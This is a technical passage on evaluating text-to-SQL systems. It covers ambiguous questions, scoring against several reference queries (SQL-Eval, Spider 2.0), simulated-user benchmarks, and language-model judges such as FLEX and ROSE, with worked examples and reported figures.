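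In the 2024 results, Llama 3 70B, the best model, had a recall of 30.7% on the ambiguous questions and 64.5% on the clear rewordings. It found every reading for only 1.9% of the ambiguous questions. GPT-4o did so for 0.4%, or 4.5% when given one worked example.

Llama also strongly preferred some readings over others. In 98% of its correct answers to attachment questions, it applied the modifier to both nouns. On a benchmark with one reference answer per question, such a preference can raise or lower a model's score on a whole class of questions, depending on which reading the annotator preferred.

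Models have since improved a great deal on both tests. Saparina and Lapata used AMBROSIA's training questions to train a model called IntentRL to write five queries covering different readings. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that IntentRL's recall on ambiguous questions is 82.4%. The paper also introduces AIR, a system that needs no special training. AIR prompts Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, for the most likely reading and then for a different one. It runs a query for each and keeps both readings only if the results differ, so it would keep both readings of "top customer" on D2 but only one on D1.

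| | IntentRL | AIR |
|---|---|---|
| AMBROSIA: every reading found | 82.3% | 75.8% |
| AMBROSIA: every reading found and nothing extra | 20.2% | 49.1% |
| AMBROSIA: different results per question | 2.99 | 1.76 |
| AmbiQT: both readings found | 52.5% | 43.9% |

The 82.3% isn't comparable with the 1.9% from 2024, because 309 of the 440 AMBROSIA questions in this test are unambiguous, and finding every reading of those just means answering correctly. A rough comparison is possible on AmbiQT, where ChatGPT found both readings for about 28% of questions in 2023, though that test used a different selection of them.

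The models had access to the database's rows when they produced these figures. With only the schema, IntentRL's figure fell from 82.3% to 66.4% and AIR's from 75.8% to 70.1%, so some of the apparent difficulty with ambiguity comes from missing information about the data.

AMBROSIA's reference queries can also be too narrow. One question asks for lobbies or terraces that can accommodate 500 people, but the reference query returns only those with a size of exactly 500. AIR's query used 500 or more, so it didn't match the reference.

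### Four ways to score an ambiguous question

Jin and colleagues removed ambiguity by rewriting questions. One BIRD question asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. It could refer to one year's race or all of them, and the answer could be a name or a driver number. Their version specifies both. This makes the score depend less on how a model interprets the question, but real users rarely ask questions this precise.

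If the question stays ambiguous, a benchmark needs a policy for scoring it. Suppose the annotator meant spending and the shop's data is D2, where the spending query returns Ben and the order-count query returns Ana. In the table below, only the "all readings" policy lets a model submit several queries, and only the "clarification" policy provides a user who can reply.

| Model's response | Annotator's reading | Any reading | All readings | Clarification |
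|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending query | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Order-count query | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both queries | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Asks "By money or by number of orders?", then writes the right query | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Requiring the annotator's reading takes little work, because each question needs only one reference. It is also fair if the model receives a note saying, for example, that the top customer is the one who has spent the most. Without such a note, the model has to guess which reading the annotator chose. If all 78 ambiguous examples in Mini-Dev had two equally likely readings, a model that always wrote a correct query for the reading it chose would still lose about 39 points out of 498, or 7.8%. The real loss is probably smaller, because models can learn annotators' habits from the training questions, though users may not share those habits.

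Accepting any reasonable reading avoids marking a model wrong for a sensible choice. Renggli and colleagues suggest storing several valid queries per question, as do Pourreza and Rafiei. The main objection is that this gives credit for a guess that may not match what the user meant. For example, an owner who asks for the "top" customer, meaning the most frequent buyer, may get the name of the biggest spender without being told how the model read the word. The benchmark would still count this answer as correct.

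Accepting more answers also lets more wrong queries pass. The faulty query that merges the two Anas adds up spending, and on D2 it returns Ana. That result fails against the spending reference, but it passes if the benchmark also accepts the order-count answer, which is Ana.

If a model must give all readings, the owner sees both names and can choose without another exchange. This works well with two readings, but a question with four independent two-way ambiguities has 16 readings. The benchmark also has to penalize extra answers, or models will list as many as they can. IntentRL found every reading for 362 AMBROSIA questions, but for 273 of them it also returned results that matched no reading.

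Yin and colleagues argue for rewarding clarification because a system that misses an ambiguity may give the user a wrong answer without the user knowing it, while an unnecessary question adds only one exchange. This holds if unnecessary questions are rare. A system that asks about every word would soon lose its users, so a benchmark that rewards clarification has to limit or penalize questions, and it also needs someone to answer them.

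For an assistant that talks to its users, asking them which reading they meant comes closest to what the shop's owner needs. Accepting any reading is a reasonable way to compare how well models write queries, but it doesn't measure how often users get an answer to the question they meant.

### A benchmark with a simulated user

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark from BIRD's team that lets models ask questions. It has 600 tasks in its full version and 300 in a lighter one. Annotators started from clear tasks and made them ambiguous, for example by replacing a precise condition with "elderly people" or by deleting a definition from the accompanying documents. The full version averages 3.9 ambiguities per task. For each one, the annotators stored the part of the reference query that resolves it.

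A language model plays the user. It classifies each question from the tested model as being about a known ambiguity, another reasonable request about the task, or an improper request, such as asking for the solution. It then writes a reply or refuses. Simpler simulated users mishandled up to 67.4% of improper requests, and this design cut the rate to as low as 2.7%. Seven models' success rates with this simulated user had a correlation of 0.84 with their success rates with human users.

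In the conversational setting, a model may ask three more questions than the task has ambiguities. It solves the task if its query passes the tests, and it gets one chance to fix a failed query. If it succeeds, it receives a follow-up task. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 25.0% of the first tasks and 16.3% of the follow-ups. GPT-5 solved only 14.5% of the first tasks, but did better when it received the clarifications that other models had obtained.

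The success rate depends only on the final query, so a model can pass by guessing. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured how often this happens with Claude Opus 4.8. They kept 171 tasks from the lighter version that the model could solve once it had all the clarifications, and then let it decide for itself what to ask:

| | Asked about every ambiguity | Left at least one out |
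|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33.9% | 40.4% |
| Wrong | 8.7% | 17.0% |

More than half of the correct answers relied on at least one assumption that the model hadn't checked with the user. Some of these assumptions may have been safe, since the model was right in 80% of the cases where it asked about everything and still right in 70% of the cases where it didn't. But in the other 30% of those cases, the user got a wrong answer with no warning about the assumptions behind it.

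The model solved more tasks when it was forced to ask more questions. It solved 64.9% with a target of two questions and 88.9% with a target of ten. But of the ten or so questions it asked with the higher target, only 4.8 on average concerned a known ambiguity. Another 2.9 were about minor points, and 1.8 were questions the simulated user couldn't answer.

Li, Gong and colleagues also tested a method called PlanPool, in which the model keeps a list of questions and can't submit a query until it has asked or deliberately dropped each one. They compared it with a method that makes the model check its query for unverified assumptions before submitting. On 225 tasks from the full version, the two ranked differently depending on the policy:

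| | Correct | Correct and asked about every ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Checking before submission | 70.7% | 33.8% |
| PlanPool | 67.1% | 48.0% |

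## Scoring against several acceptable references

If a benchmark accepts more than one answer to a question, the usual rule is to compare the model's result with every reference answer and keep the best score. Suppose question $n$ has $J_n$ reference queries, which return the tables $V_{n,1}, \dots, V_{n,J_n}$. Execution accuracy then becomes

$$\text{EX}_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{1 \le j \le J_n} \mathbb{1}(V_{n,j} = \hat{V}_n).$$

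Under this rule, adding a reference can change a query's score from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. Some of the resulting increase comes from correct queries that used to fail, and some may come from wrong queries that match an added reference.

A second reference matters only if it returns a different table from the first. The tables can differ because the output has another form (a customer number instead of a name) or because the query follows another reading of the question (most orders instead of most money). `SELECT MAX(amount)` and a query that sorts the amounts and keeps the first are worded differently but return the same table on the shop's data, so a program that compares results needs only one of them. Whether two references return different tables also depends on the data. On D1, the order-count reference adds nothing because both readings give Ana.

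### Optional columns in Defog's SQL-Eval

Differences in output form are mostly about which columns to return, and writing out a query for every combination is tedious. Defog, a company that builds text-to-SQL models, released a scoring program called SQL-Eval in 2023 that has a shorthand for this. As Wong (2023), in *Open-sourcing SQLEval*, explains, the annotator puts the optional columns in curly braces. If someone asks for a list of users and whether they like movies, the reference is

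```sql
SELECT {uid, name}, likes_movies FROM users;
```

The program expands the braces into every combination of at least one column, here `uid`, `name`, or both. Braces with $m$ columns give $2^m - 1$ combinations, so three columns give seven. Every combination also includes the column outside the braces.

SQL-Eval runs each expanded query and first looks for an exact match with the model's table. If there is none, it tries a subset comparison, which allows extra columns, different column names and a different row order. For each reference column, it looks for a column in the model's table that holds the same values in any order. It then puts the matching columns side by side and compares whole rows.

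Without the whole-row check, many wrong tables would pass. The `users` table in Wong's example also has a column called `likes_plays`. Suppose Alice likes movies but not plays, Bob likes plays but not movies, and a model returns the wrong column:

| User | Reference (`uid`, `likes_movies`) | Model (`uid`, `likes_plays`) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1, true | 1, false |
| Bob | 2, false | 2, true |

Both tables contain the numbers 1 and 2 and one true and one false, so their columns match when compared separately, even though their rows differ. With 12 users and every value equally likely to be true or false, two unrelated columns contain the same number of trues about 16% of the time, but they agree for all 12 users only once in 4,096.

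The subset step also makes the third set of columns nearly redundant. A table with `uid` and `name` passes against the reference that has only `uid`, because `name` counts as an extra column.

Annotators can still get the braces wrong. Wong lists four acceptable queries for "What are the top 3 restaurants in New York?", two of which return the average rating. But the post's reference is `SELECT {id,name}, AVG(rating)`, with the average outside the braces, so the two queries without it would fail. If the average were inside the braces, a table of three ratings with no restaurants would pass. The simplest fix is for the reference to return only `{id,name}` and for the subset step to accept the average as an extra column. Three of Wong's four queries also group by name, so they would merge two restaurants with the same name, as the shop's faulty query merges the two Anas.

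### Stored answers in Spider 2.0

Spider 2.0 compares the model's table with stored answer files. According to XLANG Lab's paper on the benchmark, the settings for each question specify one or more answer files, which columns count, and whether row order matters. In the paper's example, managers want a report on how the "Magnificent 7" stocks have performed since the start of the year. The question doesn't name any columns, so the scoring checks only the ticker symbol and the change in price, in any row order. *EviLink* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the official scoring functions and reports a numeric tolerance of 0.01. That tolerance accepts 66.67 for 66.666…, but if the program applies it as an absolute difference, it also accepts a rate of 0.025 where the right answer is 0.020.

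*Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* (2025) contrasts this rule with BIRD's stricter one and attributes the leniency to ambiguity in what users want. A gap between a system's scores on the two benchmarks therefore reflects the scoring rules as well as the questions.

Each Spider 2.0 task originally had a single reference query. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Spider 2.0, reports that the maintainers learned from later submissions that many tasks have several valid queries with different results. The maintainers have kept updating the scoring since. In its *Spider2-E* documentation, Emergence AI counts 1,544 answer files for the 547 Spider 2.0-Snow questions, about 2.8 per question. A match with any of a question's files earns the point. Emergence AI doesn't report how many questions have more than one file, but among those it discusses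 individually, some have one and others five.

There are fewer readings than files. One question about flood insurance has three files with slightly different totals for 2012, because the underlying data changed. For another question, Emergence AI wrote a single query whose result matches all three of its files, so those files don't contain conflicting answers.

XLANG Lab's paper says that checking only the essential columns greatly reduces false fails without adding false passes, but it gives no rates. The annotators tested the scoring program on deliberately wrong results and on correct results in various formats. However, the paper defines a match column by column, with no whole-row check like Defog's, so if the program ignores row order within each column, a table that gives Ana's total to Ben and Ben's to Ana will pass.

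The other gap is that extra columns let a model hedge. On D2 a model could answer the top-customer question with one row and two columns:

| top_by_spending | top_by_orders |
|---|---|
| Ben | Ana |

This table passes whichever interpretation of the question the stored answer uses. The shop's owner might be glad to have both names, but the program ignores the headings, so the table would also pass with the headings swapped.

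Zheng and colleagues describe two accepted queries that illustrate the benefit and the risk of accepting several answers. For a question about posts on the programming site Stack Overflow, the reference returns each post's title and the model's query doesn't. The title isn't essential, so the query should be scored as correct. In the other case, the reference filters political donations by the type of donor. The model's query omits the filter, yet its averages match one of the accepted answers. Zheng and colleagues caution that acceptance on one database doesn't show whether the filter is unnecessary or the match is a coincidence of the data.

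### Complete queries in IBM's toolkit

The toolkit by Hassanzadeh and colleagues stores any number of complete reference queries per question, runs them all and reports the highest score. Writing full queries takes more work than using Defog's braces, but it covers differences that a list of columns can't. For example, one correct query might return a row for each year and another a column for each year. Correct queries might also join tables along different paths or use operators that round slightly differently.

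The two methods combine well: complete queries for the readings, and braces for the columns. For "Who is our top customer?", the spending reading becomes

```sql
SELECT {c.customer_id, c.name}
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
GROUP BY c.customer_id, c.name
ORDER BY SUM(o.amount) DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The order-count reading replaces `SUM(o.amount)` with `COUNT(*)`. Two readings times three column sets make six references, which return six different tables on D2:

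| Reading | Number only | Name only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most money spent | 2 | Ben | 2, Ben |
| Most orders placed | 1 | Ana | 1, Ana |

On D1, the same six references return only three different tables, because customer 1 comes first under both readings.

With $r$ readings and $m$ optional columns, the number of references is $r(2^m - 1)$, and $r$ can grow quickly. Emergence AI found 10 to 12 points of ambiguity in the average Spider 2.0 question it examined. One question asks how many days passed between each visitor's first visit and first transaction, without specifying the date column, the time zone or what counts as a visit, among other things. Ten independent choices with two options each would give 1,024 readings. Many of these would be unreasonable or return the same result, but no annotator could check them all.

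For questions like this, it makes more sense to settle most of the choices in the wording or the notes and keep extra references for the few that remain. When Liu and colleagues adapted Spider 2.0 tasks that had several reference queries, they used a language model to reword each question so that it pointed more clearly to one of them.

### When a wrong query matches another reading

Accepting both readings lets the faulty query that groups spending by name pass on D2, because it returns Ana, who is also the correct answer under the order-count reading.

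Accepting a name without a customer number contributes to this false pass. The order-count answer is customer 1, while the faulty query's "Ana" combines customers 1 and 3. If the references required a customer number, a query that groups by name alone couldn't supply one.

D2 is also far too small to test a question with two readings. Its `customers` table contains only two distinct names, and both match a reference, so a query that picks one without looking at any orders would pass. Yes-or-no questions have the same weakness on a database of any size. If one reading gives yes and the other gives no, any query that returns either word earns the point.

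The remedy is a database on which the readings and the likely mistakes all give different answers. Call this one D3:

| customer_id | name | Orders | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 2 | 70 |
| 2 | Ben | 1 | 110 |
| 3 | Cleo | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | Ana | 2 | 60 |

Ben has spent the most and Cleo has placed the most orders. The faulty query groups by name, which combines the two Anas' spending into a total of 130, so it returns Ana and matches neither reference. A query that counts orders fails the same way if it groups by name, since the two Anas have four orders between them.

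A program that uses several databases also has to apply the best-match rule in the right order. Suppose a model's query returns the customer who placed the newest order, and that on D3 this was Ben:

| Query | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending reference | Ana | Ben | Ben |
| Order-count reference | Ana | Ana | Cleo |
| Spending grouped by name | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Customer with the newest order | Ana | Ana | Ben |

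The newest-order query matches some reference on every database: either one on D1, the order-count reference on D2 and the spending reference on D3. But it doesn't match the same reference throughout. The program should therefore pass a query $\hat{Q}$ only if a single reference $R_j$ agrees with it on every test database:

$$\text{pass}(\hat{Q}) = \max_{j} \, \min_{D} \, \mathbb{1}\big(R_j(D) = \hat{Q}(D)\big).$$

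Taking the maximum separately on each database would let the newest-order query through.

This safeguard needs reference queries, because a stored table holds the answer for only one set of rows. *Argo-Bench* (2026) counts public reference queries for 276 of Spider 2.0-Snow's 547 questions, up from 120 in earlier copies. Zheng and colleagues had a coding agent write queries that reproduce the stored answers. Together with the released queries, this gave them references for 517 questions, though people reviewed only 44 of them.

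The scoring program should also record which reference each query matched. Maintainers can report one score for the main reading and another for all accepted readings, and list the passes that depend on an alternative reading. If a reference later turns out to be wrong, they can find every pass that relied on it. The record would also have made the false pass on D2 easy to spot, where a query containing `SUM(o.amount)` matched only the reference that counts orders.

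### Writing the references

The best way to start a reference set is to have two annotators work separately from the same question, notes and schema. Each writes a query and a sentence explaining how they understood the question. If their results differ, they work out whether one of them made a mistake, or whether they chose different columns or interpreted the question differently. If both queries are reasonable, the benchmark can keep both, whereas BIRD had experts choose one.

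The annotators should write down the accepted readings before they see any model's output, because reviewers who have seen a fluent query can nearly always think of some reading that would make it correct. For example, taking "our top customer" to mean whoever ordered most recently sounds far-fetched, but it seems less so after seeing a query that interprets it that way.

No list of references will be complete, so reviewers also need to look at the queries that matched none of the references. The IBM toolkit can filter for queries that failed the comparison but that a language model judged correct, which gives reviewers a smaller set to start from, though there may still be many. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports on a system tested on BEAVER, a benchmark of company databases. On open-ended questions, model judges found its query adequate or better than the human reference in 46% of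 comparisons. But neither a judge's approval nor a plausible result is enough to add a query to the list. Reviewers should examine the query itself, name the reading of the question it follows and check it on a database like D3.

A wrong reference must be removed when the correct one is added. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), a study of people who know SQL, asked participants which country's citizens have the lowest purchasing power, which BIRD's reference takes to mean the highest inflation. The researchers mistakenly graded the answers against the reference for a different question, about the lowest inflation. Correcting the reference turned nine fails into passes and one pass into a fail. If they had kept the wrong reference alongside the right one, those nine answers would still have passed, but so would the one that should have failed.

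### Reviewing the outputs of every system

It matters whose unmatched queries the reviewers read. Suppose systems A and B each give 20 valid answers, out of 500 questions, that the references don't cover, and that five of these answers are the same. If the reviewers read only A's queries, they admit 20 new references:

| Outputs reviewed | Gain for A | Gain for B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's | 20 questions (4 points) | 5 questions (1 point) |
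| Both systems' | 20 questions (4 points) | 20 questions (4 points) |

Reviewing only A's queries puts A three points ahead, although the systems are equally good on these questions.

When Emergence AI revised Spider 2.0-Snow, it added five answer files, all from its own agent's output, for questions on which Snowflake and BigQuery give different results. This could favor its agent, which gains five questions out of 524, or almost one percentage point, if it returns the same tables again. Other systems gain only where their results match the agent's. One of the new files changes a count of Formula 1 overtakes from 28 to 20, which Emergence AI attributes to a rounding difference. If the cause is instead a mistake in the agent's query, the revised benchmark accepts a wrong answer.

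The remedy is to pool the unmatched results of all available systems for review. Reviewers can group identical tables and look at each one only once, without seeing which system produced it. They can start with the questions that most systems fail. The reference was wrong on most of the questions where SpotIt rejected every system's query, and Klopfenstein and colleagues suspect that it is usually wrong when most systems disagree with it. But agreement between systems doesn't prove that the reference is wrong, because models can make the same mistake.

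After adding new references, the maintainers have to re-score every system's stored queries, even if nobody has resubmitted them. Otherwise older systems keep scores from a stricter test. Pooling also can't help a system that didn't exist at the time of the review. If the system gives a valid answer that no earlier system gave, that answer counts as wrong until the next review, so a score should always come with the version of the reference set.

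### The effect on scores

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much scores change when a benchmark adds references and changes nothing else. Wong gives no such figure for SQL-Eval. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that scoring against a single reference can mark correct queries wrong, but they don't report scores with and without the extra references.

Spider 2.0 can't provide the figure either, because too much else changed. In July 2025, XLANG Lab reworded questions to remove ambiguities. Jin and colleagues found that the rewording affected 71 of the 121 questions with public reference queries. The lab fixed the scoring program in October, and the systems improved throughout.

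Pourreza and Rafiei's judgments imply a gain of almost eight points for DIN-SQL on Spider. This is the closest thing to an estimate of how much adding valid references raises scores, but part of the gain comes from replacing wrong references.

The experiment would take little work for any benchmark that has kept its submissions. The maintainers would score the same queries twice, once with the original reference for each question and once with the full set, and have people check the queries that newly pass. Suppose 40 out of 500 queries newly pass, and the reviewers find 30 of them correct and 10 wrong. The score has then risen by eight percentage points, six from correct queries that were previously marked wrong and two from wrong queries that are now marked correct.

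## Judging queries with a language model

No list of reference queries covers every valid query, and people can't read every query that doesn't match one. Researchers have therefore tried using a language model as a judge. The judge receives a query and some context, and decides whether the query is correct.

A deployed system usually has no reference answer to compare with, since a user such as the shop's owner may type a question that nobody has asked before. Arif and Singh (2026), in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, point out that developers can test a system on benchmarks before release but have no systematic way to notice if its accuracy drops later.

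Formal searches for counterexamples don't fill this gap, because they also need a reference query and can't process every query. SQLSolver could handle only about 30% of the query pairs in *Can the Rookies Cut the Tough Cookie?* (2024), and VeriEQL could handle 2.8%.

### Measuring agreement with experts

To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with those of human experts. The plain share of matching verdicts can mislead. If 90 out of 100 queries are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

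$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each side assigned passes and fails at random while keeping its own proportions of each. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the judge that accepts everything, $p_e$ is also 0.9, so its kappa is 0.

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *FLEX*, used kappa to test execution accuracy itself. They took 200 queries that two systems had written for BIRD, half with results that matched the reference answer and half without. Three SQL experts then judged each query and settled their differences by discussion:

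| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Results match | 79 | 21 |
| Results differ | 17 | 83 |

Execution accuracy agreed with the experts on 79 + 83 = 162 queries, so $p_o$ is 0.81. It passed 50% of the queries and the experts passed 48%, which gives

$$p_e = 0.5 \times 0.48 + 0.5 \times 0.52 = 0.5, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.81 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.62.$$

Papers often multiply kappa by 100, writing 0.62 as 62 or 62%. Kappa depends on the mix of queries in the sample, so kappas from different samples aren't directly comparable.

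### Comparing the query with the reference

In *LLM-SQL-Solver*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave the judge the two queries and the schema, but not the question. They wrote one prompt for strict equivalence and another for a looser standard.

The strict prompt, Miniature & Mull, instructs the model to make up a small database and work out what each query returns. If the results agree, the model changes some rows and looks for a difference. No database program runs the queries, so the model can get the results wrong.

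In Explain & Compare, the model explains both queries and then decides whether they differ significantly. Two queries pass if they give the user the same practical information, even if one adds a column or formats the output differently. This standard can be too loose. One worked example in the prompt treats a player's country of birth and city of birth as equivalent because both indicate where the player was born, but a user who asked for the country would probably not accept the city.

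Zhao and colleagues report that their judge, LLM-SQL-Solver, matched human preferences better than execution accuracy did on 70 pairs of Spider queries that at least three experts had labeled. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on their 200 BIRD queries, where LLM-SQL-Solver with GPT-4o had a kappa of 52.29, compared with 62.00 for execution accuracy. They blame the vague criterion of a "significant" difference and the judge not seeing the question, which it needs to tell which of two differing queries is correct.

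### Adding the question and a checklist

Kim and colleagues' own method, FLEX, gives the judge the question, the notes, the schema, both queries and a checklist that depends on whether the queries' results match.

If the query returns the same results as the reference query, the judge checks whether it might still be wrong, for example because it omits a condition, uses the wrong column or mishandles missing values. If the results differ, the judge checks whether the difference is harmless, whether the question has another valid reading and whether the reference is faulty.

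The judge is given the result tables only when they differ. When Kim and colleagues included the tables in every case, the judge's agreement with the experts fell from 88% to 82% on the half where the tables matched, apparently because identical tables made it less likely to detect faulty logic. On the half where the tables differed, including them raised agreement from 94% to 99%.

With GPT-4o as the judge, FLEX reached a kappa of 87.04. Removing the question lowered this only to 80.10, but removing the reference query and its result lowered it to 29.36. So the judge relied far more on the reference than on the question, which is a weakness on a benchmark with many faulty references. The 87.04 is likely too high, because the same 200 queries were used to choose the judge model and its inputs.

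Kim and colleagues then re-scored 50 published systems on Spider and BIRD. Scores rose by about 2.6 points on average. SuperSQL, which prompts GPT-4, rose from 57.37% to 64.08% on BIRD, while a version of CodeS trained on BIRD fell from 54.89% to 53.59%. The average score on BIRD's hardest questions fell because the judge found more false passes than false fails.

### Judging first without the reference

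Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, tried to stop the reference from dominating the verdict. They split the work between two judges, the Prover and the Refuter:

1. A query that doesn't run scores 0.
2. If the query's result differs from the reference answer, the Prover examines the question, the notes, the database description, the query and its result. It doesn't see the reference. If it rejects the query, the score is 0.
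3. If the Prover accepts, the Refuter receives the reference query, both results and the Prover's reasons, and looks for a definite mistake. It can overturn the pass or uphold it. It also records whether the question is ambiguous or the reference faulty.
4. If the results match, ROSE skips the Prover, and the Refuter compares the two queries without seeing any results.

The instructions tell the Prover to be "lenient but principled" and the Refuter to overturn a pass only on strong evidence. The Prover's prompt includes an example similar to the question about the shop's top customer. In it, the "top seller" can be the product with the most units sold or the most revenue, and a query for either passes. But the prompt is strict about counting. For "How many customers placed an order?", it lists `SELECT COUNT(customer_id) FROM orders` as wrong, which is the same mistake as in the shop's faulty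 reference.

To test ROSE, Pei and colleagues collected 585 queries that seven systems had written for Spider and BIRD. Two of five graduate students who do research on text-to-SQL judged each query independently. The collection, ROSE-VEC, keeps only the queries on which both agreed. The published scores imply that the experts judged 426 of them right and 159 wrong. These are the results with OpenAI's o3 as the judge in every method that needs one:

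| Method | Kappa | Right queries failed (of 426) | Wrong queries passed (of 159) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 25.56% | 255 | 3 |
| LLM-SQL-Solver | 12.24% | 339 | 0 |
| FLEX | 56.70% | 119 | 4 |
| ROSE, Prover only | 60.74% | 26 | 59 |
| ROSE | 80.43% | 39 | 9 |

The Prover alone accepted more than a third of the wrong queries. Adding the Refuter removed 50 of those false passes and introduced only 13 new false fails, so the reference is very useful as evidence even when it doesn't decide the verdict.

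Dropping every query on which the experts disagreed makes the test easier, because experts are most likely to disagree on the hardest ambiguous cases. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

The sample also has unusually few queries that match the reference answer, at 174 of 585 (30%). These systems normally match it on at least half of BIRD's questions and a larger share of Spider's. This low match rate helps explain why execution accuracy has a kappa of 25.56% here and 62% in Kim and colleagues' sample.

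ROSE-VEC has only three wrong queries among the matches, so it hardly tests whether a judge can catch a false pass, such as the query that merges the two Anas. The number may be low partly because the labeling screen showed the experts whether the results matched and required a comment only when they marked a query wrong.

FLEX may have scored lower partly because its rule on ties differs from ROSE's. FLEX requires the judge to check whether a query handles several rows tied for the maximum, while ROSE accepts either treatment of ties unless the question specifies one. If the experts also accepted either treatment, FLEX lost points for following a stricter rule.

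ROSE's disagreements with the experts are also often about standards. It disagreed with them 29 times on the BIRD part of the collection, and in 26 of those cases it rejected a query that the experts had accepted. About half of the 29 disagreements concerned queries that return the right answer on the current data but could fail on other data. For example, one query counts loans when the question asks for accounts, which gives the same number only if no account has more than one loan. Another 11 disagreements concerned format, such as returning 0.4 when the question asks for a percentage.

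### GPT-5's two scores

Pei and colleagues re-scored 19 models and systems on BIRD Mini-Dev, again with o3 as the judge. GPT-5 had by far the largest gap between its two scores:

| Model or system | Execution accuracy | ROSE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.74% | 88.93% | 33.19 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 52.13% | 72.21% | 20.08 |
| GPT-4o | 52.20% | 71.37% | 19.17 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.35% | 81.09% | 11.74 |
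| CSC-SQL 32B | 71.52% | 78.27% | 6.75 |
| CodeS 15B | 50.77% | 49.01% | −1.76 |

By execution accuracy, GPT-5 is almost 16 points behind CSC-SQL. By ROSE, it is almost 11 points ahead.

False fails must explain a large part of GPT-5's gap. Expert audits had found errors in about half of Mini-Dev's examples. For the four systems that Pei and colleagues analyzed in detail, the Refuter attributed roughly 45% of the disagreements between the two scores to faulty references and another 10% to ambiguous questions. GPT-5 also wrote its queries without training on BIRD, so it could not learn the annotators' habits, such as which columns they usually return. CSC-SQL and CodeS were trained on BIRD, and their gaps are small. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern with a different judge model.

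Still, 88.93% is probably too high. On ROSE-VEC, the judge accepted 90.8% of the right queries and 5.7% of the wrong ones. If it behaved the same way on GPT-5's queries, and $t$ is the share that were really right, then

$$0.908\,t + 0.057\,(1-t) = 0.889, \qquad t \approx 0.98.$$

GPT-5 probably wasn't right on 98% of these questions, since the newer GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored only in the mid-80s on Mini-Dev with corrected references. So ROSE's error rates on GPT-5's queries must have differed from those in the test. ROSE may have accepted nearly all of the correct queries, in which case $t$ would be about 88%, or it may have accepted many more of the wrong ones than it did in the test.

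The comparison with the newer model isn't exact, because corrected references still allow only one answer to each question, while ROSE accepts any reasonable reading of it. As a rough guess, if GPT-5's true accuracy was about 80%, 24 of the 33 points came from failing correct queries and 9 from passing incorrect ones.

ROSE-VEC can't settle this because it contains no queries by GPT-5. The judge, o3, is also an older model from the same company, so it may miss GPT-5's subtler mistakes. But o3 shows no clear sign of favoring OpenAI's models in general, since DeepSeek-Chat gained as much as GPT-4o.

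### Checking queries when there is no reference

*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested checks that need only the question, the schema and the query. It compared a baseline, which asks a model whether the query is correct, with two checks that take more steps.

In round-trip critique, a model translates the query back into plain language without seeing the original question, so it can't copy the intended meaning from it. The model then rates, in a separate call, how well the back-translation agrees with the original question on a scale from 1 to 5, and the query passes with a 4 or 5. If the shop's owner asks who has spent the most and the query counts orders, the back-translation should read something like "Which customer has placed the most orders?", which makes the mismatch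 easy to see.

Synthetic execution works more like a software test. A model invents a small database and states what the answer to the question should be for that data. A real database program then runs the query, which passes if its result matches the expected answer. The method assumes that reading an answer off a few rows is easier for a model than writing correct SQL. The invented data can include zeros, missing values and duplicates, such as two customers named Ana.

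Alrashed and colleagues tested the checks on queries for Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, a benchmark built on databases from the data science site Kaggle. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro for every check and took the labels "right" and "wrong" from result matching:

| Check | Wrong queries flagged | Right queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question to the model | 22.5% | 6.2% |
| Round-trip critique | 34.2% | 15.8% |
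| Synthetic execution | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| All three must accept | 63.6% | 32.6% |

The study's headline figure, 64% of errors flagged, is for the strictest combination of checks, which also rejects a third of the queries labeled right. Suppose a system writes 60 right and 40 wrong queries per 100 questions and shows an answer only if all three checks accept the query. It would show about 40 right answers and 15 wrong ones. The accuracy of the answers shown would rise from 60% to about 73%, but 45 questions would get no answer, including 20 for which the system had written a right query. That trade can be worthwhile for a hospital but not for someone casually exploring sales data.

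The checks look better once the labels are corrected. Synthetic execution had rejected 1,067 of the benchmarks' own reference queries. Alrashed and colleagues examined 90 of these by hand and found that 63 had a faulty reference or an ambiguous question:

| What synthetic execution did | Cases | Examined | Benchmark at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the reference, accepted the model's query | 358 | 45 | 43 |
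| Rejected both | 709 | 45 | 20 |

One faulty reference query should have added up the acres burned in North Carolina but filtered for New York. In other cases the check itself had failed, for example because the invented database recorded a missing height as −1, which distorted an average.

Alrashed and colleagues claim in their abstract that over two-thirds of apparent "generator failures" come from flawed benchmark labels. Their evidence is the 63 out of 90 (70%), which comes from reference queries that the check had rejected, not from a sample of the generator's failures. That figure also weights the table's two groups equally, although one is larger. Weighting their estimates by group size gives about 674 of the 1,067, or 63%, with a wide margin of error.

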